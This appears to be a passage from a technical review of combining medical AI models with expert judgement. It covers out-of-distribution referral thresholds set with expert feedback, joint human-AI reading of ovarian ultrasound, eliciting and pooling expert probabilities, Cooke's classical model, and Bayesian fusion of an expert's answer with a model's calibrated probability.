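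Hong and colleagues tested DEGRE on twelve public sets of CT, MRI and X-ray images. For their main measure, they started with the cases a method ranked as most reliable, added the others one at a time, and averaged the error rate across these steps. DEGRE reduced this measure by 68.2% on average compared with a standard ensemble.

Disagreement among the members probably does not explain the improvement. The formula uses the entropy of the average prediction, which in a yes-or-no task depends only on the highest average probability. For a question such as whether a head scan shows bleeding, the small network therefore receives no information about how the members disagreed.

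One of the most striking results also comes from very few images. On a set of head CT scans, the five-member version lowered the error measure from 0.0334 to 0.0089. The reported referral rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which implies about 30 test images. If so, the standard ensemble referred five scans and DEGRE referred two, and each made two errors on the scans it did not refer.

On COVID chest X-rays, Hong and colleagues classed 9 of DEGRE's 18 referrals as out-of-distribution, compared with none of the standard ensemble's 40. But the small network learns from errors on labelled images, and they acknowledge that a shift in the data can harm it. Their results are better evidence about difficult familiar cases than about new diseases.

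### Resetting the threshold with expert answers

Each of these signals needs a threshold. Developers usually set it on familiar cases, for example so that 95% of them pass, but this doesn't control how many unfamiliar cases also pass. The threshold may also miss its target on familiar cases. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that detectors calibrated on training data flagged familiar cases 1.94 times as often as intended, because new familiar cases differed slightly from those in the training data.

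Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use experts' answers to limit the share of unfamiliar cases that the system accepts as familiar. They call this share the false-positive rate. (Some papers, including *Self-Poisoning*, use the term for familiar cases that a detector flags.) Their method works with any score that is higher for familiar cases:

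1. Start with the threshold so high that every case goes to an expert, who decides whether it is familiar or unfamiliar.
2. Once the threshold has come down, send every case below it to an expert, along with a random sample of those above it, such as one in five.
3. For each possible threshold, use the confirmed unfamiliar cases to estimate the false-positive rate. An unfamiliar case found by a one-in-five check counts five times, because it stands for others that nobody checked.
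4. Add a safety margin for chance, which shrinks as experts confirm more unfamiliar cases.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is no more than the limit, such as 5%. Repeat after each new case.

If the estimate is 2% at one threshold and 3% at a slightly lower one, a margin of 2.5 points requires the system to use the higher threshold. When the margin has fallen to 1.5 points, the system can use the lower threshold and send fewer familiar cases to experts.

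The method is slow to start when unfamiliar cases are rare. In a simulation with a 5% limit, the system needed 1,770 cases before it could accept any without review when 20% of cases were unfamiliar, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Each total included about 354 unfamiliar cases. At the lower rate, a clinic seeing 50 patients a day would have to review every case for more than nine months.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the false-positive rate stays within the limit once there is enough data, as long as the kinds of unfamiliar case don't change. Their experiments used a smaller margin of error than the proof requires, tuned by simulation. If a new kind appears that looks more like the training data, the old cases make the estimated false-positive rate too low. Using only recent cases corrects the estimate faster but widens the margin. When the estimate minus the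 margin exceeds the limit, the system can detect the change and go back to sending every case to experts.

Moving the threshold can't fix a score that separates familiar and unfamiliar cases badly, so *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the score on the unfamiliar cases that experts find. In tests that started from an energy score, the share of familiar cases that were accepted eventually rose by over 40% compared with changing only the threshold, at the same 5% limit. But the retrained score was specialised to past cases, so it initially let through more unfamiliar ones after a shift.

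CHILD, by Ye and colleagues, uses much less expert time because physicians review only 5% of cases, mostly those just on the familiar side of the estimated boundary. The system then adjusts each new score according to whether the case resembles reviewed cases that were familiar or unfamiliar. Across four medical benchmarks, this reduced the share of unfamiliar cases it accepted from 72.6% to 60.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. When the system's own guesses replaced the physicians' answers, the share was 70.4%, so most of the gain came from the feedback. But the study simulated the physicians' answers from the dataset labels, and accepting 60% of unfamiliar cases is still far above a 5% limit.

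### Joint reading in unfamiliar hospitals

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (MICCAI 2024), Konuk, Welch and colleagues tested referral using real doctors' readings of ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. The images came from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, and tissue diagnosis determined the correct answer. Sixty-six doctors took part, half of them with more than five years' experience, and about 14 read each case. The model read each case first, and if its confidence was below a threshold, a randomly chosen doctor's answer replaced the model's.

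Konuk and colleagues tested the system on new patients from familiar hospitals, on two hospitals left out of training, and on 15 ultrasound devices also left out. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer diagnoses that were correct. A standard network's F1 fell from 0.79 at familiar hospitals to 0.72 at the unseen ones, where the models no longer outperformed doctors. With the best threshold, joint reading outperformed both the model and the doctors in all three settings. On unseen devices, it improved F1 by about 4% over either while using 75% less of the doctors' time.

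The network's confidence held up better than its accuracy at the unseen hospitals. Its ECE there was 0.039, compared with 0.047 at familiar hospitals, and its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.76, compared with 0.73. A new hospital is a milder problem than a new disease because the right answer is still one the model can give. The criticisms by Li and colleagues apply most strongly to new diseases.

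Referring more cases to doctors improved performance up to a point, then reduced it as doctors took cases on which the model was more accurate. At familiar hospitals, one method of estimating confidence worked best with 5% of cases referred and another with 40%. Unfamiliar settings needed more referrals, and Konuk and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on familiar hospitals led to too few referrals at unseen ones. The best results at unseen hospitals are therefore somewhat optimistic, since a new hospital would not know the ideal threshold.

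Newer models have since outperformed experts on images from unfamiliar hospitals. Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025), in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, tested these models on the same collection of images, one unseen centre at a time. The models had an F1 score of 83.5%, compared with 79.5% for experts and 74.1% for less experienced doctors. An unfamiliar hospital is therefore no longer enough reason to prefer the expert.

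### Is the case new to the expert too?

A detector's flag is evidence that a case is unlike the model's training data, but not that it is unfamiliar to the expert. In the study by Christiansen and colleagues, doctors' performance dropped sharply on cases where they felt uncertain, while the models' fell only modestly. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, compared human and model uncertainty on everyday images and found correlations of at most 0.35. This suggests that people could help where models struggle, but the annotators were crowd workers, and most of the images were of a familiar kind.

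Whether an expert can help depends on why the case is unfamiliar to the model. Images from a new camera may reduce a model's accuracy without affecting a dermatologist's. Lesions on dark skin may be rare both in the model's training data and in the experience of a dermatologist who has mostly treated pale patients. A newly emerged disease is unfamiliar to both the model and experts.

On a new kind of case, past results are a poor guide to how accurate either the model or the expert will be, so the deferral rule rests on little evidence. Sending the case to whoever is on duty is then a guess. It would be better to find a specialist who has seen similar cases or, if nobody has, to order a test. Konuk and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold for a new hospital by collecting a small set of local cases and doctors' readings.

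Experts' blind spots can also make the threshold unreliable, because the guarantees from Vishwakarma and colleagues and from Yamada and colleagues rely on correct expert labels. Suppose 80 of 1,000 unfamiliar lesions score above the threshold and are wrongly accepted, a false-positive rate of 8%. If experts reviewed all 1,000 but mistook 40 of those 80 for ordinary moles, the system would count 40 accepted lesions out of 960 and estimate a rate of 4.2%. It would appear to meet a 5% limit because the count would leave out the 40 lesions that misled both the model and the experts.

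## How is confidence obtained from experts, and how is it pooled?

The methods described so far take a plain answer from each expert, such as "melanoma" or "unfamiliar", which doesn't show how sure the expert is. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that if every annotator is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another, they will all give the same label, so the vote is unanimous even though each of them is nearly undecided. Experts have to be asked about their doubt for it to be recorded, and how they are asked affects what they answer.

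### Ways of asking

The most direct way to obtain an expert's confidence is to ask for a numerical probability. Collins and colleagues did this with 248 crowd workers and 1,000 of the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Each worker named the most likely category and gave it a probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked any categories that were definitely wrong. With about six workers per photograph, the averaged answers resembled distributions that earlier researchers had built from about 51 people who each named only one category. But each worker took about 32 seconds per photograph, compared with 1.8 seconds for naming one category, so six workers spent about twice as long on a photograph as the 51 people did (192 seconds against 92). The method could still suit a hospital that has only three specialists in a rare disease and so can't collect 51 answers.

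Confidence ratings given as numbers can be used directly in a formula, but they are less precise than they look. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that 50% from one annotator may not mean the same as 50% from another. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite research in which people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions, but a lot when giving a numerical range for an unknown quantity.

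Experts may also avoid the ends of the scale. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts estimated the probability that objects in images belonged to a given class. Their average estimates roughly matched soft labels from crowd workers, but were typically only 0.75 to 0.85 even on clear cases. With scores like these, a clinic that sought a second opinion on every case below 90% would send clear cases too.

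A rating scale, with options such as "probably melanoma" and "possibly melanoma", is quicker to use. But the words have no fixed probability, so the clinic has to check past cases to find out how often "probably" was right. Dermatologists may also use different words for the same level of confidence. The order of the options can affect the ratings too. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes an experiment on an online labour market in which raters saw six verbal options in random order. They chose the first option 25% of the time, when an even split would be 17%. Some raters probably didn't read the list, and others may have stopped at the first option that roughly fitted. Even so, scales with descriptive wording were much more informative than numeric ones.

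Another approach is to let people give more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with a format where the rater selects every option they find reasonable. Their subject is people who rate the output of language models, for example as toxic or not, but the point applies to lesions as well. Leaving aside careless mistakes,

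share of melanoma votes = share who accept only melanoma + (share who accept both × chance that they pick melanoma when forced)

When experts must each pick one diagnosis, their choices don't show whether they disagree or think more than one answer is reasonable. Ten dermatologists could split 6–4 between melanoma and mole because six accept only melanoma and four accept only mole. They could also split 6–4 if two accept only melanoma and eight accept both, with half of the eight picking melanoma.

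People answering a "select all that apply" question tend to tick the first plausible option and give little thought to the rest, according to survey research that Pavlovic and colleagues cite. If a dermatologist ticks only melanoma, the clinic can't be sure that they considered a mole and ruled it out.

Pavlovic and colleagues showed 480 annotators images of handwritten digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The research they cite suggests that separate yes-or-no questions make people consider each option, and that the answers are more consistent than ratings on a scale and better at revealing subtle flaws. But each image needs one question per class, which means ten for digits and would be impractical for a list of several hundred skin diseases.

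Someone also has to turn the answers into probabilities. If a dermatologist answers "yes" to melanoma and "unsure" to mole, and "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", melanoma gets 1 / 1.5, or 67%. If both count the same, it gets 50%. Pavlovic and colleagues computed labels both ways. The clinic can't tell from the dermatologist's answers which weight is right, so it would need outcomes from past cases to choose one.

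For an ambiguous lesion, it would help to know which diagnoses the dermatologist finds reasonable and how likely they consider each one. A clinic could ask the dermatologist to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each diagnosis on a short list, then to give probabilities only for those they didn't rule out.

### How well calibrated are experts?

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts who give good probabilities. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) described US programmes in which forecasters stated their own probabilities for rain and temperature ranges, and concluded that they could do so reliably. Physicians are the usual contrast. *Risk Intelligence*, a book quoted in the Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, compares a study of each profession. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain for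 the next day, it rained almost 90% of the time, but only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors put the chance at 90%.

Those figures are second-hand, and the gap is large enough to need explaining. The pneumonia figure probably comes from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published 1981), which studied physicians treating outpatients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated its probability, but they responded to differences in how informative the symptoms were and appeared to use base rates correctly. Model C had a similar fault. Its confidence put cases in a useful order but was too high. A clinic with enough past cases can correct this kind of error by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of the condition among past cases given that probability.

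More recent studies find errors in the same direction. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, trainee doctors, senior doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease in written scenarios, both before and after a test result. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports interviews with 414 doctors in Istanbul, whose estimates were too high in all six scenarios. Both studies compared the answers with published evidence about typical patients. A doctor could overestimate on these questionnaires and still be reasonably calibrated on patients they have examined.

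Feedback is the usual explanation for the difference between the professions. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and answers the same kind of question hundreds of times a year. Forecasting services also check their probabilities against what happened. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview*, for instance, plots the Center's stated probabilities that a storm would form against how often storms did form. A family doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cough may never learn whether it was pneumonia. But the professions differ in other ways. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than treating a cough unnecessarily, so the probability a doctor states may really be a judgement about whether to treat.

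Doctors can also give good probabilities in some settings. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, four groups of physicians with different levels of experience all appeared reasonably well calibrated. The groups differed mainly in how well their probabilities distinguished patients who lived from those who died. Intensive-care doctors often learn the outcome soon, which fits the feedback explanation, though survival is also less open to dispute than a diagnosis.

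Doctors' stated confidence is likely to be less reliable on ambiguous cases than on average. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, discusses earlier work by Meyer and colleagues in which doctors' overconfidence grew as cases got harder. Meyer and colleagues had expected confidence to fall along with accuracy. The dermatology study suggests this happens because judging one's own answer takes much the same knowledge as finding the right one. It also cites a review that found little benefit from warnings, rewards or clear instructions. A system that sends doctors its hardest cases and asks how sure they are may therefore be collecting their stated confidence where it is least reliable.

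### Three ways to pool the same numbers

Three dermatologists look at the spot on the patient's back and put the probability of melanoma at 60%, 70% and 90%. Several methods combine these into one number, and two of them use odds, which are the probability of melanoma divided by the probability of a mole. The dermatologists' odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 9.

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
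| Average of the probabilities | (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 | 73% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | cube root of (1.5 × 2.33 × 9) = 3.16 | 76% |
| Product of the odds | 1.5 × 2.33 × 9 = 31.5 | 97% |

Averaging, or linear pooling, is correct if one of the dermatologists has the right probability and each is equally likely to be the one who does. It protects minority views. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the average is about 26%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Averaging gives too cautious an estimate when experts have different pieces of evidence, because two people who each reach 90% for separate reasons should together be more than 90% confident.

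The geometric mean of the odds is a form of logarithmic pooling. It makes sense if the dermatologists have seen much the same evidence and differ only by random error in how strongly they think it points to melanoma. These errors should be as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it. One drawback is that a single expert who says 0% forces the pooled answer to 0%.

One argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Colson and Cooke (2017) mention this property, called "externally Bayesian", in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Suppose the patient reports that the spot has grown, and everyone agrees that growth is four times as likely with a melanoma as with a mole. The clinic can ask each dermatologist to update and then pool their probabilities, or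 it can pool first and then update. The geometric mean gives 93% either way. Averaging gives slightly different results, 91.1% or 91.7%, depending on the order.

Multiplying the odds needs much stronger assumptions. Every dermatologist must have started from a 50% chance of melanoma, and their evidence must be independent given the true diagnosis. Dermatologists looking at the same photograph don't meet the second condition, since a dark, uneven border may have influenced all three and would be counted three times. Multiplying would be more reasonable if one had only the photograph, another only the patient's history and the third only a genetic test.

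The starting point matters as well. The general formula is

pooled odds = prior odds × (odds₁ / prior odds) × (odds₂ / prior odds) × (odds₃ / prior odds)

If all three dermatologists had started from 20%, their answers would pool to 99.8%, because each would have needed strong evidence to reach 60%, 70% or 90%. If they had started from 80%, the pooled answer would be 66%, because the two who answered 60% and 70% would have found evidence against melanoma, although both still thought it more likely than not. A clinic can't tell from the three answers alone which starting point the dermatologists used.

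For readers who share a photograph, the two kinds of averaging are safer than multiplication, and the choice between them matters less unless someone gives an extreme answer. In the intensive-care study, the average of two, three or four physicians' probabilities performed better as the number of physicians grew. The best results came from combining the two types of physician who did best individually, which suggests that it matters whom the average includes. (A model's probability can enter the same formulas as one more opinion.)

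### Pooling estimates of a quantity

When experts estimate a quantity, such as how many melanomas a screening programme will find next year, they usually give a range, and ranges are easy to pool badly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. Averaging the probability distributions instead puts half the probability near each expert's range.

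The same mistake affects best guesses. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when Cooke and colleagues averaged the full distributions first, the median of the result was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights. Adding experts may not fix this, because *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that the errors in experts' point forecasts include so many extreme values that their average may never converge.

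### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights treat a good expert and a bad one alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method in the 1980s that sets the weights by testing the experts. Analysts have used the "classical model" for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes, ice sheets and food-borne disease. It works as follows:

1. Analysts choose test questions, typically about ten, from the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers or soon will, and the experts don't. An example would be how many of the 500 lesions that a hospital biopsied last year were melanomas.
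2. For each test question, and for the questions of real interest, every expert gives three values. They should think that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
3. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them.
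4. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did.
5. The information score is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated, compared with a flat distribution over the whole plausible range.
6. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Analysts choose the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the highest score on the test questions.
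7. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

For the calibration score, let N be the number of test questions, p_k the share of true answers that should fall in bin k, and s_k the share that did. Analysts compute

T = 2N × Σ s_k × ln(s_k / p_k)

and look up the chance of a value at least this large in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose ten true answers fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 in the bins has T = 6.2 and a score of 0.10. This expert is overconfident, since four answers out of ten fell outside ranges that should miss only one in ten. With twenty questions and the same proportions, T doubles and the score drops to 0.006. The score therefore measures the strength of the evidence against an expert as well as the size of the expert's errors. Colson and Cooke call it "statistical accuracy" to avoid confusion with other meanings of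 calibration, such as the one behind ECE.

Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does. For example, if three experts have calibration scores of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.001, and information scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, the products are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.0025. Even without a cutoff, the weights are then about 72%, 27% and 0.5%. The third expert gave the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence because they were wrong too often.

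### Does testing the experts improve the forecast?

Early evidence for the classical model was partly circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an analysis by Cooke and Goossens in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. They measured success with the same formula and the same questions used to set the weights.

A fairer test holds back some questions when setting the weights. Colson and Cooke review earlier tests of this kind, which had mixed results. One researcher removed one question at a time, set the weights on the rest and predicted the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Two other researchers found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased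 against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the pool used to predict that question.

They set the weights on 80% of the questions instead and tested on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. The gain came from narrower distributions. The average calibration score on held-back questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

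The record is good, but the test still uses the classical model's own score, and a study with ten test questions leaves only two for each test. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled the answers to each question at random among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If the differences between experts were just luck, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which suggests that some experts are better calibrated than others.

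It is less clear whether ten questions can identify them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Test questions may also be related to each other. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives examples such as the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. A single unexpected rise across all regions can make an expert miss on all eight questions, and the calibration score counts these as eight separate failures. In simulations, a threshold meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies with 18 to 21 questions each, Calleo estimated that the questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones,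 although the estimates varied with the assumptions used.

Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of 530 experts would fail the calibration test at the 5% level. Calleo finds the same share among 453 experts in an older collection of studies, but that share falls to 53% if the questions carry only half as much information as their number suggests. On this evidence, many experts are still overconfident, but the test itself may account for some of the failures.

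In the simulations, weights corrected for related questions did about as well as the original ones or slightly worse, because excluding a well-calibrated expert does little harm when a better one remains. The cutoff had a larger effect. Calleo scored forecasts on new questions with a standard measure, not the classical model's own. Performance weights without a cutoff had 13% to 19% less error than equal weights, while weights with the optimised cutoff gained little or nothing. The optimised version usually gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, so the pool lost the benefit of averaging. The experts were simulated, but the result is a reason to use test scores to adjust the weights rather than to select a single expert.

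The classical model is attractive for a clinic because it gives more weight to experts whose judgements match outcomes, so a dermatologist gains nothing by sharing the panel's excess caution. But the pooled forecast is still an average, so if every dermatologist overestimates the number of melanomas, the average will be too high whatever the weights. Test questions also need known answers, so in dermatology they would mostly measure skill on biopsied lesions, and that skill may not carry over to other lesions.

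### Votes, discussion and adjudication

Experts can also exchange views before anyone pools their answers. In the Delphi method, they answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, often for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator's help, and then make second private estimates without having to reach a consensus. The analyst averages the second estimates.

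The usual aim of adjudication in medical labelling is agreement. Several doctors label an image separately. If their labels differ, they read each other's comments and review the image again until they agree on one label or a senior doctor decides.

Discussion can make a group of experts more or less accurate than a majority vote. If three dermatologists each have a 70% chance of reading a lesion correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they talk first and the other two adopt the first speaker's opinion, the group looks unanimous but is right only 70% of the time. If whoever has the right answer can always convince the others, the group is wrong only when all three start out wrong, so it is right 97% of the time.

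Discussion works best when one expert can demonstrate the right answer to another. One dermatologist may point out a faint bluish patch that the others missed. Another may have misread the labelling instructions or clicked the wrong button. Discussion is good at correcting these mistakes, whereas a vote would count them as real differences of opinion.

Discussion can't supply information that isn't in the photograph. If ten dermatologists have all noticed the same features and still split 6–4, a move to 10–0 probably reflects persuasion, seniority or a wish to finish. If a clinic adjudicates 100 such lesions as melanoma and biopsies later find 60 melanomas, 40 of the seemingly certain labels are wrong. Like voted labels, adjudicated labels can therefore make a well-calibrated model look underconfident, but a vote at least leaves a record of the split.

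Anonymous rounds don't entirely remove the danger. If the dermatologists who said 60%, 70% and 90% see the group's average and return with 70%, 73% and 78%, their answers are closer together, but nobody has learned anything new about the lesion. Their opinions are also less independent, which makes it even harder to justify multiplying their odds.

Asking people why they changed their answer helps distinguish a corrected error ("I missed the patch") from a change made because "the others seemed sure". A clinic can also give some of the images to a second panel that hasn't heard the first panel's discussion. If the panels unanimously choose opposite labels, the image is probably ambiguous and neither label deserves much confidence. If they choose the same label, discussion may have corrected a mistake, though the panels may also share a bias. The clinic should always keep the first private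 answers with the final label, because the consensus doesn't show how the experts were originally split.

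## How is an expert's judgement combined with a model's probability?

A model gives a probability, but an expert often gives only a diagnosis. To combine the two, a clinic has to decide how much a dermatologist's diagnosis of "malignant" should change the model's 70% probability of malignancy. The diagnosis should raise the probability a lot if the dermatologist is nearly always right, and not at all if she calls every lesion malignant.

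In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) use the expert's past record to set how much the expert's judgement changes the model's probability.

### From an answer to a probability

The method has three steps:

1. Calibrate the model. Kerrigan and colleagues use temperature scaling, which raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% on a yes-or-no question becomes 81%.
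2. Use past cases to estimate how often the expert gives each answer for each true diagnosis. The table of these rates is called a confusion matrix. For a yes-or-no question it comes down to two numbers: sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the expert calls malignant, and specificity, the share of benign lesions that the expert calls benign.
3. Apply Bayes' rule. Multiply the model's probability for each diagnosis by the chance that the expert would give this answer if that diagnosis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

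In symbols, let mⱼ be the model's calibrated probability for diagnosis j, and φᵢⱼ the chance that the expert answers i when the truth is j. Then

P(j | expert answers i) = φᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ mₖ

Suppose the model's 70% probability for the spot on the patient's back is calibrated, and the dermatologist has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85.

| Dermatologist's answer | Weight for malignant | Weight for benign | Combined probability of malignancy |
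|---|---|---|---|
| "malignant" | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.56 / 0.605 = 93% |
| "benign" | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 | 0.14 / 0.395 = 35% |

(The dermatologist has to answer before seeing the model's output, which could change her answer.)

The dermatologist's answer of "malignant" multiplies the model's odds of malignancy by 0.80 / 0.15, or 5.3, and an answer of "benign" divides them by 0.85 / 0.20, or 4.25. The dermatologist's diagnosis is therefore the more probable one whenever the model's probability of malignancy is between about 16% and 81%. Outside that range, the model's diagnosis remains the more probable one, and the dermatologist's answer changes only its probability.

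Calibration has to come first, because an inflated 95% would fall only to 82% after "benign".

The confusion matrix also corrects for an expert's habits. The cautious dermatologists described earlier answer "malignant" for 90% of melanomas and 30% of moles. If the model gives a 70% probability of melanoma, a "malignant" answer from one of them raises it only to 88%, because they also give that answer for many moles, while a "benign" answer lowers it to 25%. The correction works only if the true diagnoses in step 2 come from biopsies rather than the votes of an equally cautious panel.

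### How well it works on photographs

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs, using answers from crowd workers. On CIFAR-10, people misclassified 4.62% of the images and one network misclassified 6.10%. Combining one person's answer with that network's output lowered the error rate to 2.85% and was better calibrated than the network alone.

Most of this gain depended on the model's probability for each image. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the network's top answer, with a separate confusion matrix for the network, the combination was wrong on 4.71% of the images, no better than the person alone.

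Ten labelled images were enough to fit a useful combination, which is surprising because a confusion matrix for ten categories has 100 entries. The method starts from a guess that the person is right about as often as the network was on its training images, with mistakes spread evenly over the other categories, and ten labels hardly change that guess. That guess suited these crowd workers, but it would suit a dermatologist who regularly misses one kind of melanoma much less well, and ten cases probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

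Another version of the method needs no true labels. It estimates the expert's error rates and the right answers together, from the pattern of agreement between the expert and the model. It would be a poor choice for ambiguous lesions, because when a model and a dermatologist make the same mistake, the method treats their agreement as evidence that both are right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

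Step 3 assumes that, for a given true diagnosis, the expert's answer is independent of the model's probability. The dermatologist in the example would have to recognise 80% of melanomas whether the model assigned them a probability of 30% or 99%. This is unlikely, because the dermatologist's answer and the model's probability are based on the same photograph.

Suppose the model's probability already accounts for everything that the dermatologist's answer reflects. Then, of the lesions the model gives a 70% probability of malignancy, 70% are malignant whether she answers "malignant" or "benign". The formula still gives 93% after "malignant" and 35% after "benign", because it counts the same features twice, once through the model and once through the dermatologist.

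The expert's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.85 are averages over all lesions, most of them clear cases. Among lesions to which the model gives a 70% probability of melanoma, she would call the same share of melanomas and moles malignant, so her answer adds no information to the model's probability.

Double counting can worsen decisions as well as distort confidence. When the model gives a 70% probability of malignancy, the combined probability always favours the expert's diagnosis. If she calls 60% of these lesions malignant, the clinic gets only 54% of them right, as in the earlier deferral example, compared with 70% if it ignores her.

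Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that among lesions near 70% she still recognises 80% of melanomas but clears only 60% of moles, because moles that the model scores highly are also more likely to look suspicious to her. Her verdict of "malignant" should then raise the probability to 82%, and "benign" should lower it to 44%. A clinic with plenty of biopsy results could measure her error rates separately for each range of the model's scores.

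With fewer results, the clinic needs a simpler model of the overlap. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) includes a measure of dependence between experts and derives a weighted form of logarithmic pooling. The clinic could apply a weight by raising the factor of 5.3 to a power between 0 and 1. After a judgement of "malignant", a power of one half raises 70% to 84%, and a power of zero leaves it at 70%. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) builds the correlation into the probability distribution, so the formula for independent sources becomes a special case.

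The opposite mistake, discounting independent evidence, can do just as much harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease so rare that neither a doctor nor an AI system alone can be confident enough to start treatment. If the disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the doctor's findings and the system's findings each multiply the odds by 100, either alone gives a probability of 9%, and together they give 91%. If both rested on the same blood test, the combined probability would still be 9%.

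Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. They then work out what happens when someone wrongly treats the two sources as independent, as the formula does. When overlap is low, adding the AI always helps the person. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong enough one improves them. When overlap is high, the combination is never the best choice, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

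### Overlap grows as images get harder

Kerrigan and colleagues checked the independence assumption on their own data. On CIFAR-10, people's answers and the networks' were close to independent once the true category was known. They also used ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs in 16 categories with four levels of added distortion. A measure of dependence rose from about 0.12 at the lowest distortion level to more than 0.31 at the highest, though they still describe the dependence as weak.

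The combination's calibration also got worse as distortion increased. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.040 at the lowest level of distortion to 0.085 at the highest, while the network's barely changed, from 0.072 to 0.073. Combining still reduced mistakes on the most distorted images, from 22.1% to 19.6% for one network, even though the resulting confidence was less well calibrated than the network's alone.

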